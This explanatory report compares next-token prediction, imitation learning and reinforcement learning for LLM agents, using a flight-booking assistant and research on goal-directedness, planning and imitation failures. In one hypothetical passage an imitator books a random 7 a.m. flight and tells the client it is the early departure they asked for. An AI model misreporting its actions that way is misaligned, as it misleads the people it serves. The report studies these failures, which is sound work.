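# From predictive models to goal-directed agents: imitation, offline reinforcement learning and online reinforcement learning

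## What do prediction, imitation and reinforcement learning each train a model to do?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of existing text, which produces a base model that predicts how a text continues. But many products built on such models now work as agents that browse websites, run programs and fill in forms. Their users care whether the task is done correctly, which is different from whether the text was likely.

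Two main kinds of further training close some of that gap. Imitation learning adjusts the model to do what an expert did in the same situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn a higher score, called reward. We can compare the two using an assistant that has to book a flight on an airline's website. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task to explain what an agent fails to learn when it studies only other people's successful bookings.

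### States, actions and rewards

The standard terms come from reinforcement learning, and Murphy (2024) defines them in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent interacts with an environment, here the website. The state is the situation at a given step, here the customer's request and the page on the screen. An action is what the agent does in that state, such as clicking a button or typing a date. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is a number that scores what happens, say 1 if the finished booking matches the request and 0 if it does not.

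The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. (Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1; with a single reward at the end, the flight example can do without one.) The horizon is the step at which the attempt ends, and in practice it is often a cap. The tests in *WAREX* (2025), a study of how reliably web agents work, stopped agents after 20, 25 or 30 steps, depending on the agent. With horizon $T$, the value function of a policy $\pi$ is the return to expect from a starting state $s_0$:

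$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0\right]$$

The expectation averages over the policy's own random choices and over whatever the website does in response.

In an invented example, the assistant has reached the page of search results, and we have records of 100 people who reached the same page. Seventy took a flight from the top of the list, and 60% of them ended up with the right booking. The other 30 filtered the list first, and 90% of them got it right. In total, 69 (42 + 27) booked correctly, so a policy that behaves as these people did has a value of 0.69 on this page. An action's advantage is its success rate minus that value, which is +0.21 for filtering and −0.09 for taking the top flight.

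Text generation fits the same scheme. In the account that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, give, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

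where $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, its weights. A language model is therefore already a policy before anyone trains it to act. There is one complication for the flight assistant. When a model writes an essay, the next state is simply the old text with one more token on the end. When it writes a command to click "Search", the website adds text of its own, and the model does not control what that text will be.

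### Two objectives

Prediction and imitation train a model to increase the log-likelihood, while reinforcement learning trains it to increase the expected reward.

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{log-likelihood}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]}_{\text{expected reward}}$$

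On the left, both the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the model does well by giving high probability to what the dataset contains, regardless of whether the customer got the right ticket. On the right, only the prompt comes from the dataset. The model writes $y$, and a reward function $r$ scores it.

On the results page, the two objectives have different optima. Let $p$ be the probability of taking the top flight. The log-likelihood of the record is proportional to $0.7\log p + 0.3\log(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=0.7$, so the best imitator copies the 70/30 split and books correctly 69% of the time. The expected reward is $0.6p + 0.9(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=0$, where the model always filters and books correctly 90% of the time. A model can therefore predict these people perfectly and still have a success rate 21 percentage points below the best achievable.

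Prediction and imitation train a model to match a distribution. To a first approximation, so does reinforcement learning with yes-or-no rewards, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. Its target is the distribution of the model's own responses, restricted to the successful ones. This target changes whenever the model does, whereas the target in prediction and imitation is fixed because the dataset is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the training gradient also weights each sampled response by its reward.

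### Five ways to train the flight assistant

| Training | Data | Number that training raises | Does the model meet the results of its own actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Existing text of every kind, from airline pages to travel forums | Log-probability of each next token | No |
| Imitation of expert sessions | Recorded bookings by skilled people or stronger models | Log-probability of the expert's actions | No |
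| Imitation of successful sessions | Only the recorded bookings that ended well | Log-probability of the actions in them | Only if the model made the bookings, and then only its successes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | A fixed record of good and bad bookings, with rewards | Estimated return | No new ones |
| Online reinforcement learning | Fresh bookings that the model makes during training | Expected return | Yes |

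Next-token prediction and imitation of experts use the same loss, but they differ in the choice of text and in which tokens count toward the loss. A base model learns to predict all of its training text, including error messages and advertisements. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for imitation learning on a base model, developers typically mask the parts that the model will not have to write. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, excludes system messages, user turns and tool outputs from the loss. Of the 44.5 billion tokens in its fine-tuning data, 27 billion count toward the loss.

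Zhang and colleagues point out that expert demonstrations don't show a model what happens after an action the expert did not take. If no expert typed an impossible return date, for example, the training data contain neither the error message that follows nor an example of how to recover.

Developers can add reward to imitation by discarding failed sessions before training. On the results page, that leaves 42 sessions in which people took the top flight and 27 in which they filtered. An exact imitator of those 69 sessions filters 39% of the time instead of 30%, and its success rate rises from 69% to about 72%. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) do this with a model's own conversations in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*. The model tries to solve problems with help from a teacher model, and fine-tuning uses only the dialogues that reach a correct solution.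 They call this a form of offline reinforcement learning, which is defensible because reward determines what stays in the data, but the update is still imitation.

Offline reinforcement learning in the fuller sense also uses the failures. It can compare the average result after each action, 0.9 for filtering and 0.6 for the alternative, and learn to filter every time, even though most people in the record didn't. But the people who filtered may also have been more careful at every later step, so filtering may explain only part of their better results. The record also has no results for actions nobody tried. If the page has a calendar of fares by date that nobody in the record opened, any estimate of the value of opening it is a guess.

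With online reinforcement learning, the assistant can open the calendar and see what happens. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and training raises the probability of the choices made in rollouts that score well. The assistant must still try the calendar at least occasionally, because reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes," according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training.

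Reinforcement learning also needs a place to practise and a way to score each attempt, and a live airline site provides neither. Practising there could mean buying thousands of real tickets, and Zhang and colleagues note that a form may seem to go through without any sign of whether each field was right. Researchers therefore build copies of websites. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes working clones of real sites, with accounts, search and saved changes, whose databases can be reset byte for byte. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) pairs each task on its rebuilt sites with a criterion for success, such as a particular word that the answer must contain. *WAREX* uses another set of replicas, where either a fixed check of the stored data or a language model can judge success. It uses the language model, which it describes as more accurate.

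On-policy and off-policy are easy to confuse with online and offline. Data are on-policy if the current version of the model produced them, and off-policy otherwise. Bookings that last week's version of the assistant made are off-policy, as Zhao and colleagues use the term, even when training continues to collect new ones.

### The order of training, and what happens after release

Current models go through several of these stages in sequence. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a September report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on its model of that name, is good evidence of usual practice because the laboratory deliberately kept to established methods. It trained the model to predict 45 trillion tokens of text and images, then applied what it calls the "standard paradigm" of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation (the model writes attempts and is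 corrected using a teacher model's probabilities). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes the same order, with a short fine-tuning phase to teach the formats of responses and tool calls, then large-scale reinforcement learning. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), on a model for scientific work, also follows this order. Fine-tuning goes first because it makes useful attempts likely enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen them. Not all developers follow the same sequence. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent made by fine-tuning an existing model on synthetic sessions. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the laboratory still trained each specialist model by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but then used distillation in place of a final round of mixed reinforcement learning.

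After training, the weights usually stop changing. Public debate often confuses learning from fresh attempts during training with learning from use after release. The flight assistant may have made a million practice bookings on a cloned website and still learn nothing from the ticket it buys for a customer today. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this common practice "train-then-fix" and argue for moving away from it wherever a reward signal remains available after release. One of their examples is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that became strong by playing against itself but did not keep learning when it competed. They describe such systems as trained "offline", meaning before deployment. In this report, self-play counts as online reinforcement learning because the program learns from new games as it plays them.

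Developers have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark results, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights, so a model that changes loses its certification. One exception is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. It learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Behdin and colleagues report that one round of release, data collection and update takes an hour and a half to two hours. After this training, the system showed 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

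An agent can also adapt during use without any change to its language model. The agent in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) experiments with business software and keeps a written list of rules about how the software behaves. When the software changes, the agent adapts only by revising the list.

### A behavioural test for goals

None of these objectives determines whether a model is goal-directed, meaning whether it chooses actions because of their outcomes. If the assistant has only memorised a sequence of clicks, it will score perfectly as long as customers want the same flight and the airline keeps the same layout. We can test whether it is goal-directed by asking for another destination, or by swapping what two buttons do and telling it about the swap. A goal-directed assistant should change its actions accordingly.

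*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. Its smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the opposite one. Going right therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, these percentages swap, and a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will go left.

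A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies produced by reinforcement learning fail too. Training in a different world would have produced a different policy, but the frozen policy generally will not adapt. Language models are harder to classify because their prompt can describe the goal and circumstances, so the same frozen weights can produce different actions when the description changes. Researchers can therefore run the test within a single session.

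Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model was shown a whole grid as text and had to move around its walls to a goal square. Reflecting the grid, rotating it, or swapping the start and goal made no statistically significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

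The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. So the model adapted to a change of layout but still moved towards an object that only looked like part of the task. This suggests treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree, at least for this model. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model that cannot find the way may behave much like one that is not trying to. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew and the walls became denser, although the goal stayed the same.

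## Can a model trained only to predict pursue a goal?

GPT-OSS-20B, the model that navigated the grids, was trained further after learning to predict text, so its behaviour cannot show what a model trained only to predict can do. The relevant evidence comes from base models, which have not had this further training. Researchers disagree about whether a base model can pursue a goal, but they are often answering different questions: whether its behaviour reaches goals, whether it plans internally, or whether its training objective rewards success. The training objective does not reward success, but the evidence suggests that a base model's behaviour can reach goals with the right training text and prompt, and that at least one base model plans a short way ahead.

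### The argument from predicting agents

The case for goal pursuit rests on three premises:

1. Much of the training text records people pursuing goals.
2. Predicting those people in a new situation requires working out what would serve their goals there.
3. A prompt can state a goal, so that the likeliest continuation is one in which somebody pursues it.

If all three hold, a good enough predictor that reads such a prompt will produce actions that serve the goal.

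Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, puts the first premise in formal terms. A writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ about what to communicate, and produces a text $U$. The distribution of texts in the world is then

$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p(B,D)\; p(I \mid B,D)\; p(U \mid I)$$

A language model is trained only on the texts, but the opening of a document carries information about its writer. A model that predicts the rest well should therefore infer something about the writer's beliefs and desires, and use it. Andreas acknowledges that some real training text comes from automatic processes or from people with no particular message.

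Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A small neural network learned to predict the articles without being told which type of author wrote each one. A simple classifier could still identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, it produced text that fitted that type's beliefs 89% of the time.

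Goals are much more complex than beliefs about a list of facts. To study them, Andreas uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, which still left 42% untruthful. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, fewer than 20% were truthful. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions, so the difference came from the kind of writer the model was predicting.

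The first premise is weaker for the tasks agents now do, because people write about booking flights far more often than they record every click and the page that came back. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, suggests how much this matters. The model's developers took a version trained on reasoning problems but not on records of tool use, and gave it and a rival base model the same introductory training on agent tasks. Their version did substantially worse than the rival on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use records to the pretraining data closed much of the gap. The developers also added attempts from their own reinforcement learning runs to that data, so a modern base model may already have learned to predict the behavior of models trained with reward.

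The second premise is that predicting a skilled person's choice in a new situation requires working out which options meet the goal. Suppose a prompt describes a skilled travel agent whose client must reach Lisbon before noon on Friday, and then lists six flights that appear in no training document. Remembering other people's choices would not help, so to predict which flight the agent clicks, a model has to work out which ones arrive in time.

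Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a person can take more ability than being that person. For example, a list might give the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, say, 89 by 97, but a model that reads 8,633 has to factor it to predict the next entry. Similarly, an actress can guess which mistakes you will make without being prone to them herself.

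These examples show that the prediction task still rewards ability beyond the human level. They don't show how much of that ability a real network acquires, and Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models won't factor large numbers. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post objected that its argument is about the training task, but its title is about the trained model. That objection seems right, and it applies to the second premise generally. A model that has learned a shortcut may predict familiar travel agents very well and fail on the six new flights.

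Alignment researchers have also disagreed about whether a model that imitates a goal-directed person must itself be goal-directed. Some argue that it must, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the person would do in unfamiliar situations. The opposing argument is that the imitator may not follow when the person's goal changes. Suppose a network is trained once on sessions in which a travel agent looks for flights to Lisbon. If the agent switches to Porto, the network will keep looking for flights to Lisbon, unless it also learned how the agent picks destinations. Greater ability would also affect the two differently. A more capable travel agent would get more clients to their destinations on time, whereas a more capable imitator would reproduce the original agent's choices more faithfully, including those that led to missed connections. An imitator can therefore do the same sort of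 calculation as the person it copies while taking both its aim and its level of skill from that person.

Stating a goal in the prompt makes text about pursuing it more likely, but that text won't necessarily describe success. If the prompt reads like a thriller and a jewel thief is boasting about a perfect plan, an accurate predictor may well write that the thief sets off the alarm. The same model will write the detective's next move just as readily. For this reason, some people call a base model a simulator and distinguish it from the characters it simulates, who have the goals and disappear when the scene changes.

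The behavioural test in the previous section doesn't require us to say where the goal is. If changing "Lisbon" to "Porto" in the prompt changes the clicks to match, the combination of model and prompt passes the test, even though the weights favour neither city.

### What the training objective rewards

Levine, a reinforcement learning researcher, sets out the main objection in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay from shortly after the release of ChatGPT. The essay argues that there is "simply nothing in the objective that incentivizes actually succeeding at a given task." A model trained to maximise likelihood assigns the right answer to a maths problem a higher probability than a wrong one only because people typed the right answer more often.

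The prediction loss doesn't give extra weight to the tokens that decide whether an answer is correct. If a model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is $-\log p$. With $p = 0.1$ the loss is about 2.3, whether the token is the digit that decides the answer or a choice between "so" and "thus". In a solution of 200 tokens, the deciding digit contributes one of the 200 terms in the loss, whereas a reward for a correct final answer depends entirely on that digit. Levine compares the predictor to an architect too busy getting the style of the columns right to check that the building will stand up.

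This argument is about incentives, and it doesn't rule out skilled behaviour. Levine notes that people get better code by opening a prompt with a claim to be an expert Python programmer, as we would expect from Andreas's account. Levine thinks a language model is best understood as a model of how people behave, and that a reinforcement learning algorithm can use this model while supplying the goal.

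Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, says that language models have no goals. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called having a goal the essence of intelligence. Patel suggested that next-token prediction is a language model's goal. Sutton replied that this is "not a substantive goal", because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. Patel agreed that it is not a goal about the external world.

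Sutton is right about how a base model trains. Its guesses never alter the text that comes next, so training doesn't reward it for steering a document towards passages that are easy to predict. We shouldn't treat minimizing the loss as the model's goal. But this doesn't tell us how the model behaves once somebody connects it to a website. Its tokens then do change things, and we need experiments to find out whether those changes serve the customer.

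Sutton also said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, which is too strong for a base model. Its training text includes program output, error messages and the results sections of scientific papers, where the next words depend on what happened. Sutton's deeper complaint, that the model will not change when events differ from what it predicted, is part of his separate argument for learning throughout life.

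One of Patel's two replies on goals was that a model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of getting maths problems right. Sutton partly agreed. He said that a system can have the goal of finding a proof in maths, but that the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. However, Patel offered the example in defence of adding reinforcement learning to language models, so it is little evidence about whether a model trained only to predict can pursue a goal.

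Patel's other reply was that imitation gives a model a good prior, or a reasonable starting point. The model gets some answers right from the outset, and training on experience can build on those. Sutton rejected this too, because he thought a prior has to be a guess about some truth, and there is no right thing for a language model to say. But once a developer adds a reward, some answers are better than others, and the prior can be a guess about which ones are better.

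### A chess model that beat its teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used chess to test whether a predictor with no incentive to succeed can outperform the people it learned from. The researchers trained small language models of 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The models were never shown a board or a list of rules. The researchers trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating, then rated it by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

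The version trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500, and the version with a cap of 1300 reached about 1500. Both did so only at a low sampling temperature. Temperature, written $\tau$, controls how strictly a model keeps to its likeliest choices. In the usual form, it turns each learned probability $p(a)$ into

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{b} p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

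At $\tau = 1$, the model samples each move as often as it predicts people would play it. At 0.001, the setting used for these ratings, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting where $k$ experts contribute equally to the data in every situation. A perfect imitator then samples from the average of the experts' policies, and its expected reward is the average of theirs:

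$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the best of its members. Always choosing the likeliest move changes this, because it amounts to a majority vote.

Suppose three independent advisers each have a 60% chance of choosing correctly between two options. All three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such advisers it would be right about 98% of the time.

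A model can improve even more on the experts it imitates when they have different strengths. Suppose two players choose among four moves, and one always finds the best move in openings but picks at random in endgames, while the other does the reverse. If the two phases are equally common, each player is right 62.5% of the time. In either phase, the average of their policies gives the best move a probability of 62.5% and each of the others 12.5%, so a model that learns this average and always picks the likeliest move will always play the best one.

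The vote helps only if the most popular choice is a good one. If the three advisers were each right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 35.2% of the time. In the flight example, most people made the worse choice, so a very low temperature would cut an exact imitator's success rate from 69% to 60%.

In chess, weak players blunder in different ways, so the good move is still the most likely one. Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. According to Stockfish's estimates, it raised the 1000 version's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 points in some.

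The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because its data were less varied, and they found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. That fits their theory, but three versions are too few to establish it.

So a predictor can pursue its teachers' aim more successfully than any of them, without any reward in its training. However, the researchers chose the low temperature themselves, and they describe the effect as removing errors. They say it is not evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert could not.

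### Measuring how fully a model pursues a goal

Winning more games could reflect more skill or more effort towards the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

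Here $R_\pi$ is the model's actual return, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the return from random actions, and the maximum is the best return possible for a policy with the model's own level of ability, so a model with low ability can still score 1 if it uses that ability fully. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and the model achieves 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

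To estimate the maximum, the researchers tested each ability separately and simulated what the model would achieve if it used all of them. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat.

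These models are several generations old, and the measure has a weakness that would also affect results for newer models. Developers often train models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of that goal, not of any goals that training has produced.

Arghal and colleagues found another kind of lapse in GPT-OSS-20B. On grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% on the same grids without the key. Keys usually matter in games and stories, so this may be a habit left over from learning to predict text, though we can't tell from the experiment which stage of training produced it.

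All of these models had been trained to do more than predict. Such tests are difficult to run on a base model, which may continue the instructions instead of following them. *APTBench* (2025) avoids this problem by turning agent tasks and successful attempts at them into multiple-choice and text-completion questions. Scores on these questions correlate closely with how well the models later perform as agents. But recognising a good next step is easier than carrying out a whole task, and the benchmark measures a base model's potential as an agent, so it does not show how fully the model pursues a goal before further training.

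### Does a predictor plan?

Researchers can also look inside the network to check whether it anticipates later words. Anticipating them can help it predict the next word, because the people who wrote the text often knew what they would say later. For example, someone who writes "an" has usually already thought of the noun.

Finding information about a future word inside a model is not enough to show that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, could predict many future outputs of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can read from places in the network where changing the activity changes the output. By this standard, some evidence from the grid experiments is suggestive at best. Arghal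 and colleagues decoded a rough map and several planned moves from GPT-OSS-20B, and the model's actions broadly agreed with both, but a probe alone cannot show that the model used this information.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to prepare a suitable context for it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". The smallest models always produced "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In this larger model, they found features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for "accountant" that were active before the article appeared. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed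 made it more likely.

This is planning one word ahead. The researchers also tested rhyming couplets, where a writer might choose the rhyme first and build the line towards it. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but seldom shaped the rest of the line around it. The main experiments used versions of Qwen-3 tuned to follow instructions, so we cannot conclude from them alone whether the planning came from prediction.

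In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They counted a feature as planning if it pointed to a future word and suppressing it changed the next word, changed something between the next word and the future word, and removed the future word.

In one programming task, the tuned model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma after the list's name. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. On other tasks, and on a rhyming couplet, the same model improvised one word at a time.

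The base model also planned, but less effectively. Among tasks that the tuned model could solve, the base model consistently solved those that needed only improvisation and did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refined an existing ability. They left out tasks that the tuned model failed, which favours that model and makes the size of the gap uncertain. The finding that the base model plans does not depend on this comparison, but it plans for the next piece of a program, which is much more limited than planning for an outcome such as a correct booking.

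## Why can an accurate imitator act badly?

A model that accurately predicts what experts do can still perform much worse than the experts when it acts in their place. It may treat its own choices as evidence of something only the experts knew. A small mistake may take it into situations the experts never faced. Because training gives it the correct beginning of each answer, it may learn a shortcut that fails when it must write that beginning itself. These are separate failures, and a larger model or a longer record of expert behavior will not fix all of them.

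### Treating its own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes to explain the problem. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many records that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

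Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that someone opens and $o$ what they find. While the model only watches, it predicts as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty:

$$P(o=\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_{\theta}P(o=\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1$$

This is correct, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

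Now suppose the model has to choose. It has no information about where the prize is, so following its own prediction means picking a box at random. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it will again predict a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, but half the time the box will contain a frog.

The error comes from the term $P(\theta\mid a)$. The expert's choice carries information about where the prize is, but the model's choice doesn't, because the location of the prize had no influence on it. The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which means that something outside the recorded process set the action. An intervention tells us nothing about $\theta$, so the original probabilities stay in place:

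$$P(o=\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_{\theta}P(o=\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The flight assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose the travel agents in its training data spoke to each client by phone, and nobody recorded the calls. Agents booked the 7 a.m. flight only when the client had asked to leave early, and then ordered an early taxi. An imitator with no information about what the client wants may pick the 7 a.m. flight at random, order the taxi, and tell the client that this is the early departure they asked for.

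The damage can grow over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and treats the pull as the expert's. The imitator's odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than any one of the other arms, then rise by a factor of 6 (0.6/0.1). If the pull pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 3 (0.75/0.25), which leaves them twice as high as before the pull.

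In one simulated run, such an imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, won five times, and never tried the best arm. It settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs shown. In the three runs where the imitator treated past pulls as interventions, it found the best arm and mostly stayed with it.

The corrected imitator uses Thompson sampling, a standard reinforcement learning method for balancing trying new options against using those that already look good. Before each choice, it can draw one value of $\theta$ at random from its current probabilities and do what the expert would do if that value were true. It updates these probabilities using only the outcomes of its actions, and under broad conditions it comes to behave like the expert.

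A neural network doesn't keep an explicit list of probabilities for $\theta$, so it has to learn this behaviour. Ortega and colleagues propose a method they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The network predicts the expert's next action.
2. It samples an action of its own from that prediction and takes it, and the environment responds.
3. An expert who knows $\theta$ reveals what they would have done at that point.
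4. The loss is the negative log-probability that the network gave to the expert's action.

During this training, the network's own actions add no information about $\theta$ beyond what it could already infer, so it learns not to use them as evidence. It learns to predict observations as usual.

The method needs an expert who is present during training, because the question in step 3 can't be answered from recordings. If the network takes a different action from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the network's action doesn't help, because $\theta$ may have been different in that recording. Even a dataset of every possible sequence would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and said it would need assumptions about what the expert knew.

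The problem is harmless when the model receives the same information as the expert. If a label shows which box holds the prize, $\theta$ is observed and the two formulas give the same answer. The observations don't have to state the hidden fact, as long as it can be inferred from them. For the flight assistant, a transcript of the phone call in the prompt would be enough. Ortega and colleagues expect this to be true of many practical uses. But the same confusion can return when a developer asks a model for a successful attempt, because the model may attribute lucky successes to skill.

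Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, measured the effect in a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use. It learned from games in which experts opened a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game, but the other five changed, and only the experts knew them. The researchers compared the model's predicted chance that the lock would open with the true chance, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the model trained on its own games, with its failures marked as failures. The model then opened the lock in 17% of games, up from 16%, so the extra training mostly corrected its predictions about success and hardly improved its play.

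### Small errors and unfamiliar states

An imitator that sees everything the expert saw can still act badly, because its mistakes change what it sees next. If the flight assistant enters the wrong month, it reaches a page that the experts' recordings don't cover. This is a case of distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in training and those in use.

The classical analysis measures how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the total cost to expect from policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound for an imitator $\pi$ of an expert $\pi^*$:

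$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the first mistake, which can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and the other comes from the later steps, which can all go wrong as a result.

Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step until its first one, and never recovers from it. On average, it loses 0.53 steps in a 10-step task and 1.97 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. In a 100-step task, it loses about 37 steps on average. The bound for that task is $100^2\times 0.01=100$ steps, which is the whole task, so it guarantees nothing at this length.

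Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a learner to imitate the expert's recordings. The learner then attempts the task, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken. These labelled states join the dataset, a new learner trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the flight assistant ends up in the wrong month, the dataset will now include examples of how to get back. Finally, the developer keeps the learner that does best in validation.

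With enough rounds, DAgger produces a policy $\hat\pi$ that satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

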